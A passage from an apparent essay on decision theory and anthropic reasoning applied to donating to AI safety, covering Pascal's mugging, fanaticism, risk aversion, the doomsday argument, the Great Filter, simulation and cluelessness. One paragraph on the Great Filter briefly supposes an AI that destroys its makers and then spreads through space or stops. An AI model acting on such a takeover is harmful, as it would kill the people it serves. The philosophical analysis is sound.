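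Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's mugging" turns this into an objection. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* describes a shifty man who asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. If you doubt him, he can offset this by promising to save more people. A fanatic seems bound to pay him eventually.

Kaczmarek would refuse to pay the mugger, but he would pay a warlord who promised to release medicine for millions of children if it snowed in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now, even if the two offers had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is improbable but fits our best understanding of the world, whereas the spell can work only if that understanding is badly wrong. He proposes that we may ignore outlandish outcomes, which can happen only if a theory we scarcely believe turns out to be true, but not outcomes that are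 merely improbable.

AI safety work passes this test, because a donation could pay for the research that prevents a disaster even if our current understanding of physics and history is right. The test is harder to apply to estimates of 10^24 future lives or more, which assume space settlement and conscious software.

### The chance that one person makes the difference

A donor deciding whether to fund AI safety work needs to know the chance that the donation averts a catastrophe, which may be tiny even if the catastrophe is likely. For this reason, the comparison with Pascal's mugging can't be rejected just because many experts put the risk from AI at 5% or 10%, as people sometimes do. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum illustrates this with an example. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to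 guarantee heaven in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should still keep your wallet, because the stranger almost certainly cannot do what he promises.

The post's author still thinks an individual's chance is high enough, because most people are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, since the same is true of people who want to change policy on any other subject, and most of them fail.

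A better defence compares AI safety with ordinary precautions. Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that a one-in-a-million chance is large enough for the usual rules of decision-making to apply. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million crashes fatally as a result. Pilots still train for engine failure and plan for it before every take-off, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to devastate the planet, although the chance of such an impact is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century. In an election with more than ten million voters, a single vote can have less than a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, yet many people think it is worth casting for the sake of everyone else.

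Voting is the weakest of these comparisons, because a vote also changes the winning margin, which can influence politicians even when the vote does not decide who wins. Precautions are also usually a small burden on each person, while a career in AI safety takes decades that someone could spend on other good work. Lewis would treat that as an objection to the size of the sacrifice. Someone who thinks a precaution requires too much can show this by multiplying its benefit by the probability of that benefit and comparing the result with the sacrifice, without a special rule against small probabilities.

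Lewis also argues that we should sometimes judge choices as a group. He roughly estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries an 8-in-a-million risk of injury. Someone who ignored risks of that size would never look, and after crossing one road a day for 70 years would have had about an 18% chance of being hurt. Lewis therefore suggests that a chance is large enough if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of grouping the choices. The $10,000 gift fails this test by itself but passes easily as part of the billion-dollar programme.

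Combining many people's small chances of success does not always produce a large one. If a million people paid the mugger, their combined chance of saving anyone would hardly be higher than one person's, because the spell works for all of them or for none. Donations to AI safety raise the combined chance more if they fund separate attempts to solve the problem, though every attempt would fail if the problem had no solution.

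Even the whole programme has only a 1-in-10-million chance of securing a billion-year future (1 in 10,000 × 0.1%). Raising that to one in a million would cost about $10 billion, assuming no diminishing returns. By Lewis's standard, the programme's benefits to people alive today are therefore not Pascalian, but much of the support for the overriding-priority claim might be.

This objection applies less to the claims about public spending and delay, because governments and large companies can change the risk by more than an individual can. Shulman and Thornley hope that their package of measures will lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 1 in 1,000 over a decade, and a long slowdown might lower the risk from AI by several percentage points.

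### Why small probabilities are hard to ignore

The main argument for fanaticism uses a chain of small trades. Suppose you can save 100 people for certain. A 99% chance of saving 1,000 seems better, and a 98.01% chance of saving 10,000 seems better still. Each further trade reduces the chance of success by a hundredth of its current value and multiplies the number of people by ten. After 1,375 trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If each trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements cannot make things worse, that remote chance of saving a vast number of people is better than saving 100 for certain.

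Someone who ignores all probabilities below one in a million has to refuse the last of these trades, although it lowers the chance by only a hundredth of its value, as each earlier trade did. People can also avoid fanaticism by capping how much an outcome can count, but then they must eventually refuse to give up a tiny amount of probability for a far larger benefit. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism must either rank similar gambles differently when the stakes are larger, or choose between options based on absurdly small differences in probability.

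His strongest objection concerns events that nobody can affect. In a simplified version, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100. Your safe option saves one life whatever the number is, and your risky option saves 1,000 lives if the number is 100 and none otherwise. Suppose you also don't know how many good lives there were in an ancient Egyptian village, but you know that there were as many as the machine's number, unless that number is 100, in which case there were none.

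With the safe option, the total number of lives is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. With the risky option, the totals are the same, except that 1,000 replaces 100. The risky option therefore stochastically dominates the safe one, meaning it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. It seems irrational to choose a dominated option. If so, a person who would otherwise choose the safe option must change their mind because of a village that vanished thousands of years ago. The same reasoning applies to much smaller probabilities if there is enough uncertainty about the past.

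The principles behind this argument also create a problem for fanatics. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examines gambles like the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and the prize doubles with every toss. The game pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so its expected value is infinite. A gamble that pays 1, 3, 7 and so on with the same probabilities is clearly worse. Yet two of the worse gambles can be linked so that together they always pay exactly as much as two of the better ones. If we ignore what we cannot affect and always prefer the dominant option, we must then prefer the two better gambles to the two worse ones, even though both pairs pay the same total. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, replies that the argument's premises can still be defended.

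A general refusal to be fanatical also leads to inconsistency. The *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* explains that a person who always prefers a small improvement in every outcome to a small chance of an astronomically better outcome can make a series of choices that leaves them with something worse, by their own standards, than what they started with.

The intuition against fanaticism is also unreliable evidence. Wilkinson cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. People who treat those two probabilities alike are poor judges of how much weight to give a small probability.

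These arguments make it hard to defend a fixed cut-off below which probabilities are ignored. They do not establish fanaticism, the view that any gamble is worth taking, however unlikely to succeed, if the possible benefit is large enough, because the principles that support it conflict with one another in gambles like the St Petersburg game. A donor can reasonably give less weight to remote possibilities, but cannot reasonably dismiss AI safety merely because one gift has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction.

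### How long the effects have to last

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) tests whether later disasters would cancel the advantage of preventing extinction now. He compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with giving $1 million in cash to very poor people, which he values at 3,000 years of healthy life.

In his models, the spending raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, and he counts only the benefits after that. They last until an event that makes the original success irrelevant. This could be a later catastrophe that destroys civilization anyway, or the rise of another civilization that would have replaced humanity if it had died out. If such events have a constant yearly rate r, and humanity stays on Earth at about its present size, then

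value of the spending ≈ change in chance of survival × 6 billion healthy years ÷ r

Tarsney deliberately uses a very low estimate of what $1 million can achieve. He assumes that all of humanity's work for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys a proportional share of that increase, or 2 in 100 trillion. The spending then beats cash transfers only if r is below 1 in 25 million a year, which is a hard condition for a civilization on one planet to meet.

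In his other model, civilization spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star. The number of stars it can use grows roughly with the cube of time, so a long future is worth far more. In this model, the spending is the better choice if r is below about 1 in 5,500 a year. Tarsney considers a rate that low plausible but far from certain.

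The result depends heavily on what the money achieves. At the billion-dollar programme's rate, $1 million raises the chance of survival by 1 in 10 million. If that increase holds over the next thousand years, the spending beats cash transfers even without a long future in space and with r at almost 20% a year. Someone who accepts the programme's assumed effect therefore has little reason to worry that later disasters will cancel its advantage over cash transfers, although such disasters could still greatly reduce the total benefit.

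Tarsney also allows for uncertainty by giving a 0.1% probability to space settlement and, if it happens, small probabilities to a very stable civilization, fast travel and enormous numbers of digital minds. With these probabilities, the spending has more than ten billion times the expected value of cash transfers, even on his low estimate of what $1 million achieves. But almost all of that value may come from a combination of events that together have a probability of 10^-18 or less.

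He suggests testing how far a choice depends on such possibilities by removing the best and worst outcomes of each option, a little at a time, until the ranking changes. If removing outcomes with a combined probability of 10^-18 is enough to change it, only someone willing to be guided by minuscule probabilities should choose the spending. If $1 million lowers the risk by about 1 in 10 million, and the other favourable assumptions are more likely than not, the ranking might not change until one ignores probabilities of 1 in 100 million or higher. The longtermist case is therefore much less fanatical for someone who thinks that AI safety work is effective.

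### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Attitudes to risk can matter even if no probability is too small to count. A person may especially want to avoid terrible states of the world, making no difference, or acting on uncertain probabilities. These attitudes have different implications for AI safety.

Aversion to terrible outcomes sounds like a reason to prevent extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that it can be the opposite, because a long future full of misery would be far worse than no future. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that ranks outcomes from worst to best and weighs each one as follows:

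weight = R(chance of doing at least this well) − R(chance of doing better)

If R(x) = x, the weights are ordinary probabilities. Pettigrew uses R(x) = x^1.5, which gives bad outcomes extra weight. A person with this attitude is quite cautious, but not bizarrely so, and would rather save 36 people for certain than take a 50% chance of saving 100.

The table applies his theory to a donation that lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.999%. The other futures become more likely in proportion to their original chances. Values are in years of very happy life.

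| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight | Change in expected value | Change in risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million | +1,010 million | +4.8 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | 99% | 98.5% | +1 million | +1.5 million |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% | About 0 | About 0 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million | −10 million | −15.2 million |
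| Total | | | | +1,001 million | −8.9 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so the donation does a great deal of good in expectation. The risk-averse person, however, gives the miserable future almost five times the weight of the happy one. Preventing extinction then looks harmful, and hastening it looks better than doing nothing.

Pettigrew argues that this could apply even to people who are not risk-averse themselves. He thinks a climber leading a roped team should turn back if three of its eight members would rather do so than risk serious injury. He concludes that when our choices could harm others, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them, and most people are cautious. He doesn't say that anyone should act on the result. Many readers will take it as a reason to reject one of the premises, and he leaves open which one.

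The result holds whatever the initial chance of extinction, but it depends on how unlikely a long and happy future is. If that future remains a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, the risk-averse person should favour preventing extinction once the happy future's probability is above about 1 in 10,000. So if humanity has a 1-in-1,000 chance of lasting a billion years, and most such futures are happy, Pettigrew's conclusion no longer follows. A more cautious person, with R(x) = x², would still reach it unless the happy future had a probability of at least about 1%.

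It also depends on what the donation does besides preventing extinction. If the donation also prevented the miserable future from becoming more likely, its risk-weighted effect would be a gain of about 6 million. Pettigrew replies that an organisation working to end humanity could also spend money on making any surviving future better. This answers the claim that preventing extinction must be the best option. But work that only makes misery less likely is good on either attitude to risk. For the agenda claim, aversion to bad outcomes therefore favours much the same work as giving priority to suffering.

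### Wanting to make a difference

Donors who prefer malaria nets to AI safety are often less worried about the worst futures than about spending their money and achieving nothing. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better.

They ask the reader to compare two actions whose results depend on a coin toss. The table shows one version of their example, with outcomes in units of value.

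| Choice | Heads | Tails | Difference made, heads | Difference made, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| Action A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Action B | 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 |

Action A always makes a difference of 10, while action B has a 50% chance of making no difference. Someone averse enough to making no difference will choose A. But the world's total value is equally likely to be 10 or 20 after A, and equally likely to be 10 or 22 after B. B is therefore stochastically dominant, so anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose it.

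The problem gets worse when several people act. In another of their cases, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one succeeds. If both men want to be sure of making a difference, they choose the safe projects, which between them save four lives and do some harm. The risky projects would also have saved four lives, without the harm. Greaves and colleagues call this a collective defeat of goodness, since the group is certain to do less good than it could have.

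AI safety donors are in a similar position to Rio and Renzo. If 100,000 people each refuse to give $10,000 because the gift will probably achieve nothing, together they give up a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving everyone. Each can reasonably want to have helped someone, because that would make their own life more meaningful, but this matters little compared with a better outcome for the people they are trying to help. A person who is averse to risk in the state of the world does not have this reason to avoid AI safety, and may have a stronger reason than usual to reduce the chance of catastrophe.

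### Uncertain probabilities

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. For example, many people would rather bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. Donors with this preference may prefer to fund malaria nets, which researchers have tested, over AI safety work, whose effect on risk nobody has measured.

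This attitude can also lead a group to do less good. Suppose one donor bets on a black ball and another on a red ball, and a winning bet saves ten lives with the known urn or eleven with the unknown urn. Exactly one of them will win if they bet on the same urn, so together they are certain to save one more life if both choose the unknown urn. Greaves and colleagues add that the chance of extinction is already highly uncertain, so trying to lower it need not make the world's future any more uncertain.

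Uncertainty about the size of the effect matters most if only present people count. A cautious donor who uses the lowest estimate of the programme's effect, which Jones's model implies, pays $1 million for each present life saved, but only $80 per life if future people count too. A real chance that the work raises the risk is more serious, because the project can then look harmful to a donor who gives extra weight to the worst estimate.

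### Comparing causes

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* applies these attitudes to particular causes. It models two existential risk projects, neither of them specifically about AI. The "risky" project could do a great deal of good but might backfire, while the "conservative" one has smaller expected benefits and is more likely to help. The paper models each project with effects that last 100 to 1,000 years and with effects that last 10,000 to 100,000 years.

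The table gives the results as approximate multiples of the benefit from spending the same amount on malaria nets. The fourth column is for a donor who would need at least a 5% chance of saving 1,000 people to choose that gamble over saving ten for certain. A donor who maximized expected value would accept a 1% chance.

| Project | Neutral about risk | Averse to bad outcomes | Averse to making no difference | Strongly averse to uncertain probabilities |
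|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long-lasting | 5,000 | 1,000 | Worse than nothing | Worse than nothing |
| Conservative, long-lasting | 2,000 | 400 | Worse than nothing | 1,600 |
| Risky, shorter-lasting | 80 | 10 | Worse than nothing | Worse than nothing |
| Conservative, shorter-lasting | 30 | 4 | Worse than nothing | 20 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Better water for farmed shrimp | 80 | 25 | 8 | 4 |

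Aversion to making no difference weakens the case for existential risk work the most. Even a donor who needed only a 3% chance of saving the 1,000 people would reject all four existential risk projects. But Greaves and colleagues show that this attitude is also the hardest to reconcile with benevolence, so it is a poor reason to give up on the cause. Aversion to uncertain probabilities is easier to accommodate, because a donor can choose conservative projects over ones that might backfire. The same considerations apply within global health. A campaign for road safety laws with a 24% chance of success is about as good as malaria nets in expectation, but a fairly mild aversion to making no difference at least halves its value relative to nets.

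Many of the inputs are guesses, and Rethink Priorities models small donations without diminishing returns, so the difference between long-lasting and shorter-lasting projects is more informative than any single number. Existential risk work whose effects last tens of thousands of years can far outperform every alternative, even for donors who are averse to bad outcomes or uncertain probabilities. If the effects last only centuries, cage-free campaigns do about as well as the best existential risk project for a risk-neutral donor, and better for all other donors.

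The campaigns do well because hens are probably sentient, billions of them live in poor conditions, and there is good evidence that the campaigns help them. The campaigns' advantage over malaria nets depends on a hen's capacity to suffer or feel pleasure, compared with a human's range. Rethink Priorities uses an average of 0.29 of the human range. If the true figure is between 0.01 and 0.04, the campaigns are still probably better than nets, but by less than a factor of ten.

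## What our place in history implies

Nearly all the long-term value of the billion-dollar programme comes from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years. Estimates of that chance usually start from the dangers we face. Some philosophers think the estimates should also consider when we live, because if humanity lasts that long, we are among the first millionth of all the people who will ever live. Anthropic reasoning is the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist and from where and when they live. Its two main rules often lead to different conclusions.

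### Two rules and a coin toss

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, they create one person, in room 1. If it lands heads, they create two people, in rooms 1 and 2. You are one of these people, and you don't yet know your room number.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, which is all the actual observers who are relevantly like you. Both results of the toss produce at least one observer, so the probability of heads is still 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in your position they contain. Heads produces two people who might be you and tails produces only one, so the probability of heads is 2/3.

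You then learn that you are in room 1. This was certain if the coin landed tails but only 50% likely if it landed heads, so learning it halves the odds of heads. The probability of heads falls to one in three under SSA and returns to 50% under SIA.

### The doomsday argument

About a hundred billion people have lived so far, so your birth rank, or place in the order of human births, is about 10^11. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 99.9% chance that 2 × 10^11 people will ever live and a 0.1% chance that 10^17 will. The 0.1% chance of the larger future contributes the 10^14 expected lives on which the longtermist case relies.

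Under SSA, your chance of having any particular birth rank is 1 ÷ N, where N is the number of people who will ever live. Your rank is therefore 500,000 times as likely if humanity has the smaller future. This lowers the probability of the larger future from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500 million, and its contribution from 10^14 expected lives to about 200 million.

Assuming an even larger future does not help. A future of 10^24 people is ten million times as large, but it also makes your early rank ten million times less likely, so it too contributes 200 million expected lives. In general,

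expected lives from a large future ≈ its original probability × number of people in the small future

The smaller future still contains another hundred billion people. In expectation, the programme saves about 10 million of them, as well as 800,000 people now alive, at about $93 each. It therefore saves 54 times as many lives per dollar as malaria nets, down from 50,000 times before the update. Brandon Carter and John Leslie's doomsday argument thus threatens the claim that AI safety is an overriding priority much more than the claim that it is the best place to donate.

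Brian Tomasik, who writes for the website Reducing Suffering, once took the argument as a reason to work on near-term problems. If a future is a thousand times as large but a thousand times less likely, the two factors cancel, leaving only the difficulty of influencing it. If we had only a 1% chance of predictably affecting the far future, near-term work would do a hundred times as much good.

Tomasik later found that the penalty may be much smaller if the universe contains many civilizations. Long-lived civilizations have more members, so a random observer is more likely to belong to one, and this offsets much of the surprise of being early. If we have no idea what share of civilizations last long, and those that do are 1,000 times as populous as the others, the odds against ours being long-lived are about 6 to 1, not 1,000 to 1. If they are 500,000 times as populous, the same formula gives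 odds of only about 12 to 1. Tomasik now doubts SSA itself.

### Choosing between the rules

The self-indication assumption (SIA) fully cancels the doomsday argument. SIA multiplies the odds of the larger future by 500,000, because that future contains 500,000 times as many people. Taking your birth rank into account then divides the odds by the same factor, which returns the probability of the larger future to 0.1%.

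*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and stranger conclusions. For example, a bomb might be set to destroy the world only if a random number generator, choosing from 1 to 50, picks 47. The odds against 47 are 49 to 1. But if 10^17 people will live unless the bomb explodes, someone who reasons by SSA should think 47 about 20,000 times as likely as all the other numbers combined.

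In a case from Nick Bostrom, Adam and Eve are the only people, and they know that if they have a child, billions of descendants will follow. They firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Adam can expect a deer to appear without going out to hunt.

A defender of SSA can avoid these results by choosing a narrower reference class. Bostrom suggests that the minds of the far future may differ too much from ours to belong in it, in which case our early birth rank is no evidence about how many of them there will be. This is plausible for digital minds with different concerns and ways of thinking, but much less plausible for people like us, and the figure of 10^14 is based on a billion years of such people.

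Bostrom also describes a case that is awkward for SIA. Physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between their two remaining theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely. This is hard to accept, but SSA's result in the bomb case seems worse, because it overrides a known physical chance. SIA is probably the better rule, so the original doomsday argument is a weak reason to expect a short future.

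### The empty sky

SIA can also support pessimism. Astronomers see no sign of other civilizations spreading through space. The economist Robin Hanson inferred that a "Great Filter", one or more steps that almost nothing gets past, must lie between dead matter and a civilization that settles the stars. The filter is behind us if life hardly ever begins, and ahead of us if civilizations like ours hardly ever go on to settle space.

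Katja Grace argued in *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* (2010) that the self-indication assumption (SIA) makes it much more likely that the Great Filter is ahead of us. Her model has three planets and three stages of life. We are at the middle stage, and one planet always reaches the last stage.

| Where the filter is | Planets that reach the first stage | Planets that reach our stage | Planets that reach the last stage |
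|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between the first stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| After our stage | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the three possibilities start out equally likely, under SIA their probabilities are in the ratio 1:1:3, because three times as many planets reach our stage if the filter comes after it. With a million planets, the ratio is 1:1:1,000,000. SIA cancels the doomsday argument but not this update, because the two futures in the doomsday argument contain equally many people at our stage of history, whereas Grace's three worlds do not.

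Using SSA instead does not reliably avoid the conclusion. Grace (2010) applied three rival rules to the problem in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* and found that all of them can imply a higher extinction risk than we would otherwise think. SSA gives different results under some assumptions, however.

An AI takeover is a poor candidate for the filter, as Grace also pointed out. An AI that destroyed its makers and then spread through space would be at least as noticeable as the civilization it replaced. If this happened often, we would expect to see the results, or not to be here because an AI had already used our planet for something else. An AI that killed everyone and then stopped would fit better. Asteroids also fit badly, because a filter has to stop nearly every civilization and some would be lucky enough to escape them.

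Whatever keeps civilizations from spreading through space does not have to kill them. A civilization that stayed on its own planet for a billion years would be as hard to see as one that died out, and the cautious estimate of 10^14 future lives assumes only that humanity lasts that long on Earth. Grace's argument therefore most weakens estimates of 10^24 or more, which depend on settling space.

If the filter kills civilizations at about our stage, we may have little hope of avoiding it. Carl Shulman observed that many of those civilizations must have noticed the danger and tried whatever seemed sensible. Our adopting a strategy is then evidence that it doesn't work, unless we have an unusual reason to think nobody else tried it.

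### Whether we are in a simulation

Grace's argument assumes that only people on real planets find themselves at our stage. Bostrom's simulation argument gives a reason to doubt this. He argues that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations survive long enough to be able to run many detailed computer simulations of people like us, almost none of those that could run them choose to, or we are almost certainly living in one.

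Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with Shulman, argues in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* that SIA strongly favours the last of these. Suppose a civilization spread across galaxies would simulate a trillion times as many people in our apparent position as there would be if early civilizations were common and nearly always failed. SIA then favours the simulation hypothesis by a trillion to one. It no longer gives us a reason to think real civilizations fail at our stage, since some must survive to run the simulations.

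This is not very reassuring. If we are not simulated, the simulated people drop out of the comparison and Grace's argument applies again. If we are, our future may still be short, because simulating a galaxy takes far more computing power than simulating a planet, and whoever runs the simulation may stop it before we spread through the galaxy.

The programme's long-term benefit also shrinks if it depends on our not being simulated. If the chance that we are unsimulated is 1%, the expected benefit falls from 10 billion lives to 100 million, at $10 per life. If the chance is one in a trillion, it falls to a hundredth of a life. Xu and Shulman do not endorse using SIA this way and prefer something closer to anthropic decision theory, in which we work out what everyone in our position should do. The real future can then still count in full, because any unsimulated people who reason as we do will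 make the same choice.

### Whether we could be so important

Longtermists usually think that people alive today have an extraordinary opportunity, because they live in a time of perils and can help humanity get through it. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) turns this into a new doomsday argument. He measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference any action open to them could make to the total value of history.

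Suppose that 10 billion people live through the dangerous period, and that nobody before or after is as important. If 100 billion people ever live, those 10 billion are the most important 10%. If 100 trillion do, they are the most important 0.01%. Under SSA, you are a thousand times as likely to be one of them if humanity dies out soon, so someone who was 95% confident of survival should lower that to about 2% on learning that they are one.

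Mogensen argues that SIA cannot cancel this shift. You first learn that you are "here now", at a place and time that exactly one person occupies whether humanity survives or not. Learning this already offsets the extra weight SIA gives to larger populations. It also implies that you were born before anyone who will exist only if humanity survives, so your birth rank adds no evidence and the original argument fails. But it does not tell you how important you are, so your importance is further evidence, and using SIA again to cancel its effect would be double counting.

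That is the most doubtful step. Under SIA, you count the people who are in your position given everything you know. The same 10 billion important people exist in both futures, so the count favours neither. Mogensen can reply that knowing you are "here now" is different from knowing that you live in the time of perils, but it is unclear why describing your position differently should change the odds of extinction.

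Even someone who accepts the argument need not expect extinction. Mogensen considers two other possibilities. The risk might stay high forever, which would make our situation ordinary, but a risk of 15% a century would still make extinction within 450 years more likely than not. Or we might be much less able to affect the risk than we think. He leans towards this second answer, but is unsure whether it would remove existential risk from the list of top priorities.

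### The hinge of history

Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) defines the influence of a time as how much expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. He concludes that we are quite unlikely to be among the most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number.

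One of MacAskill's arguments uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to set a starting probability. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential people is 1 in 100 million. Raising this to 1 in 10 would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill notes that for a barely significant result from a randomized trial, this ratio is about three, and he doubts that informal arguments about AI can do much better. If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, we should suspect that the pack wasn't shuffled. Similarly, if we conclude that we are among the most influential people ever, we should suspect our reasoning, because people easily exaggerate the importance of their own time. Over two thousand years ago, for example, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his king to conquer the rival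 states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

His other argument is that influence has been growing. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, knew nothing of most existential risks, and thought slavery was natural. We would rather that person had left their money to us. People two hundred years from now may feel the same about us. At a 5% real return, our money would be about 17,000 times as large by then.

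Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that the first argument starts from the wrong claim. MacAskill's version of the hinge hypothesis assumes that humanity will survive, which would leave no urgency about preventing extinction. Parfit's point was that survival is in doubt. If it is, the right starting probability is the average of 1 ÷ N, not 1 divided by the average of N, where N is the number of people still to come, in millions. In the running example, the average number still to come is about 10^14, which suggests a chance of 1 in 100 million. But there is a 99.9% chance that only 10^11 people are still to come, so the correct figure is about 1 in 100,000. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation is the last, the figure rises to at least about 1 in 77,000.

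Mogensen also objects that the second argument shows at most that direct spending achieves more than it used to. A donor needs to know how direct spending compares with investing, which may have improved just as much. The line between the two is also unclear, since MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending.

Mogensen's reply greatly weakens the statistical argument, but the advice to be suspicious of our own reasoning still stands. The case for investing looks weaker than it did in 2020, when MacAskill thought technological progress could well slow down. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and force decisions that are hard to reverse.

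A donor can choose between spending now and spending later without knowing whether this is the most important time in history. At a 5% annual return, a fund grows to 1.63 times its size in ten years. Spending now is therefore better if a dollar spent in ten years would reduce the risk by less than about 61% of the amount a dollar spent today would. If transformative AI arrives within that time, much of the opportunity to reduce the risk may be gone. MacAskill's comparison with people two centuries from now matters only if those people will still face the danger from AI.

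### The anthropic shadow

Our existence might also distort risk estimates based on the past. If a catastrophe had wiped out all life on Earth, nobody would be here to find evidence of it. Several authors have concluded that the historical record therefore makes such disasters seem rarer than they are, an effect known as the anthropic shadow.

Teruji Thomas argues that the anthropic shadow does not exist. Rose (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, found his paper persuasive, and a commenter illustrated its point with a planet where the yearly risk of a deadly supervolcano is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. The world lasts at most two years, with one observer each year. Under both SSA and SIA, an observer in the second year should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36%, because survival is evidence of safety. With two planets, SSA gives 38%, but the commenter attributes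 the slight gap between the two rules to the ordinary doomsday argument.

The dispute hardly affects estimates of AI risk, because advanced AI is new and a long history without it cannot show that it is safe.

### Effects on people now alive

These arguments can change the chance of extinction, the size of the future or our ability to influence either, which the table calls leverage.

| Argument | Chance of extinction | Size of the future | Leverage |
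|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument, under SSA | Higher | Much smaller | Efforts to survive look likely to fail |
| Doomsday argument, under SIA | No change | No change | No change |
| Great Filter ahead | Higher, but not mainly from expanding AI | Little or no space settlement | Low for any strategy others would try |
| Simulation | Someone may end the simulation | Probably small if we are simulated | Low over the real future if we are simulated |
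| Mogensen's argument | Higher, unless we have little influence | Much smaller, unless we have little influence | Very low, if that is the way out |
| MacAskill's doubts | No direct change | No direct change | Perhaps lower than in later centuries |

Someone who counts only present people can ignore the size of the future, but not the other two effects. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity dies out now, after 10^11 births, and that otherwise the smaller future of 2 × 10^11 people is almost certain. Under SSA, the chance of extinction rises to 18%. The programme's effect also grows slightly, and the cost per present life saved falls from $1,250 to about $760.

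The result is very different if survival would certainly lead to 10^17 people. Extinction then looks 99.999% likely, and a programme that cuts the physical chance from 10% to 9.99% raises our confidence in survival by only 1 in 100 million. It saves 80 present people in expectation, at $12.5 million each. Someone who relies on SSA and expects survivors to have a vast future may therefore have to give up even the public-spending claim. This is the same kind of result as Adam's deer, and it is another reason to doubt SSA.

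Mogensen's suggestion that we are nearly powerless would also undermine the case for protecting present people. If survival would lead to a vast future, the work that saves everyone now alive also secures that future, so anyone who could do it would be extremely important. Grace's argument has much less effect on the case for AI safety, because the filter may be centuries away and is probably not an expanding AI. For a donor who counts only present people, the argument would be a reason to pay more attention to other dangers if they could strike within a lifetime. MacAskill's advice to invest for two hundred years would not help this donor, because everyone they want to help would be dead by then.

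## Whether we can tell which way our actions push

In every version of the running example so far, the billion-dollar programme lowers the risk of extinction. But money spent on AI safety may also speed up AI development or help a less careful company take the lead. Its effects will continue for as long as there are people, and the later ones could be far larger than the intended one. If all the consequences of an action count, we may therefore have no grounds for thinking it good on balance, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

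### Harmless and troubling ignorance

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, separates a harmless kind of ignorance from a troubling one. Suppose you help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both your journeys, which delays or hurries other people. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds means that a different child is born, with a different life and different descendants. These effects do not fade with time, and they do not reliably cancel out, because the sum of many independent effects, each equally likely to be good or bad, tends to grow with the square root of their number. The sum of a million such effects is typically several hundred times as large as any one of them.

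Helping the old lady may therefore do great harm, but that is no reason not to help her. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. Because the two are equally likely, the unknown effects cancel out in expected value. The remaining difference is the benefit to the old lady, which favors helping.

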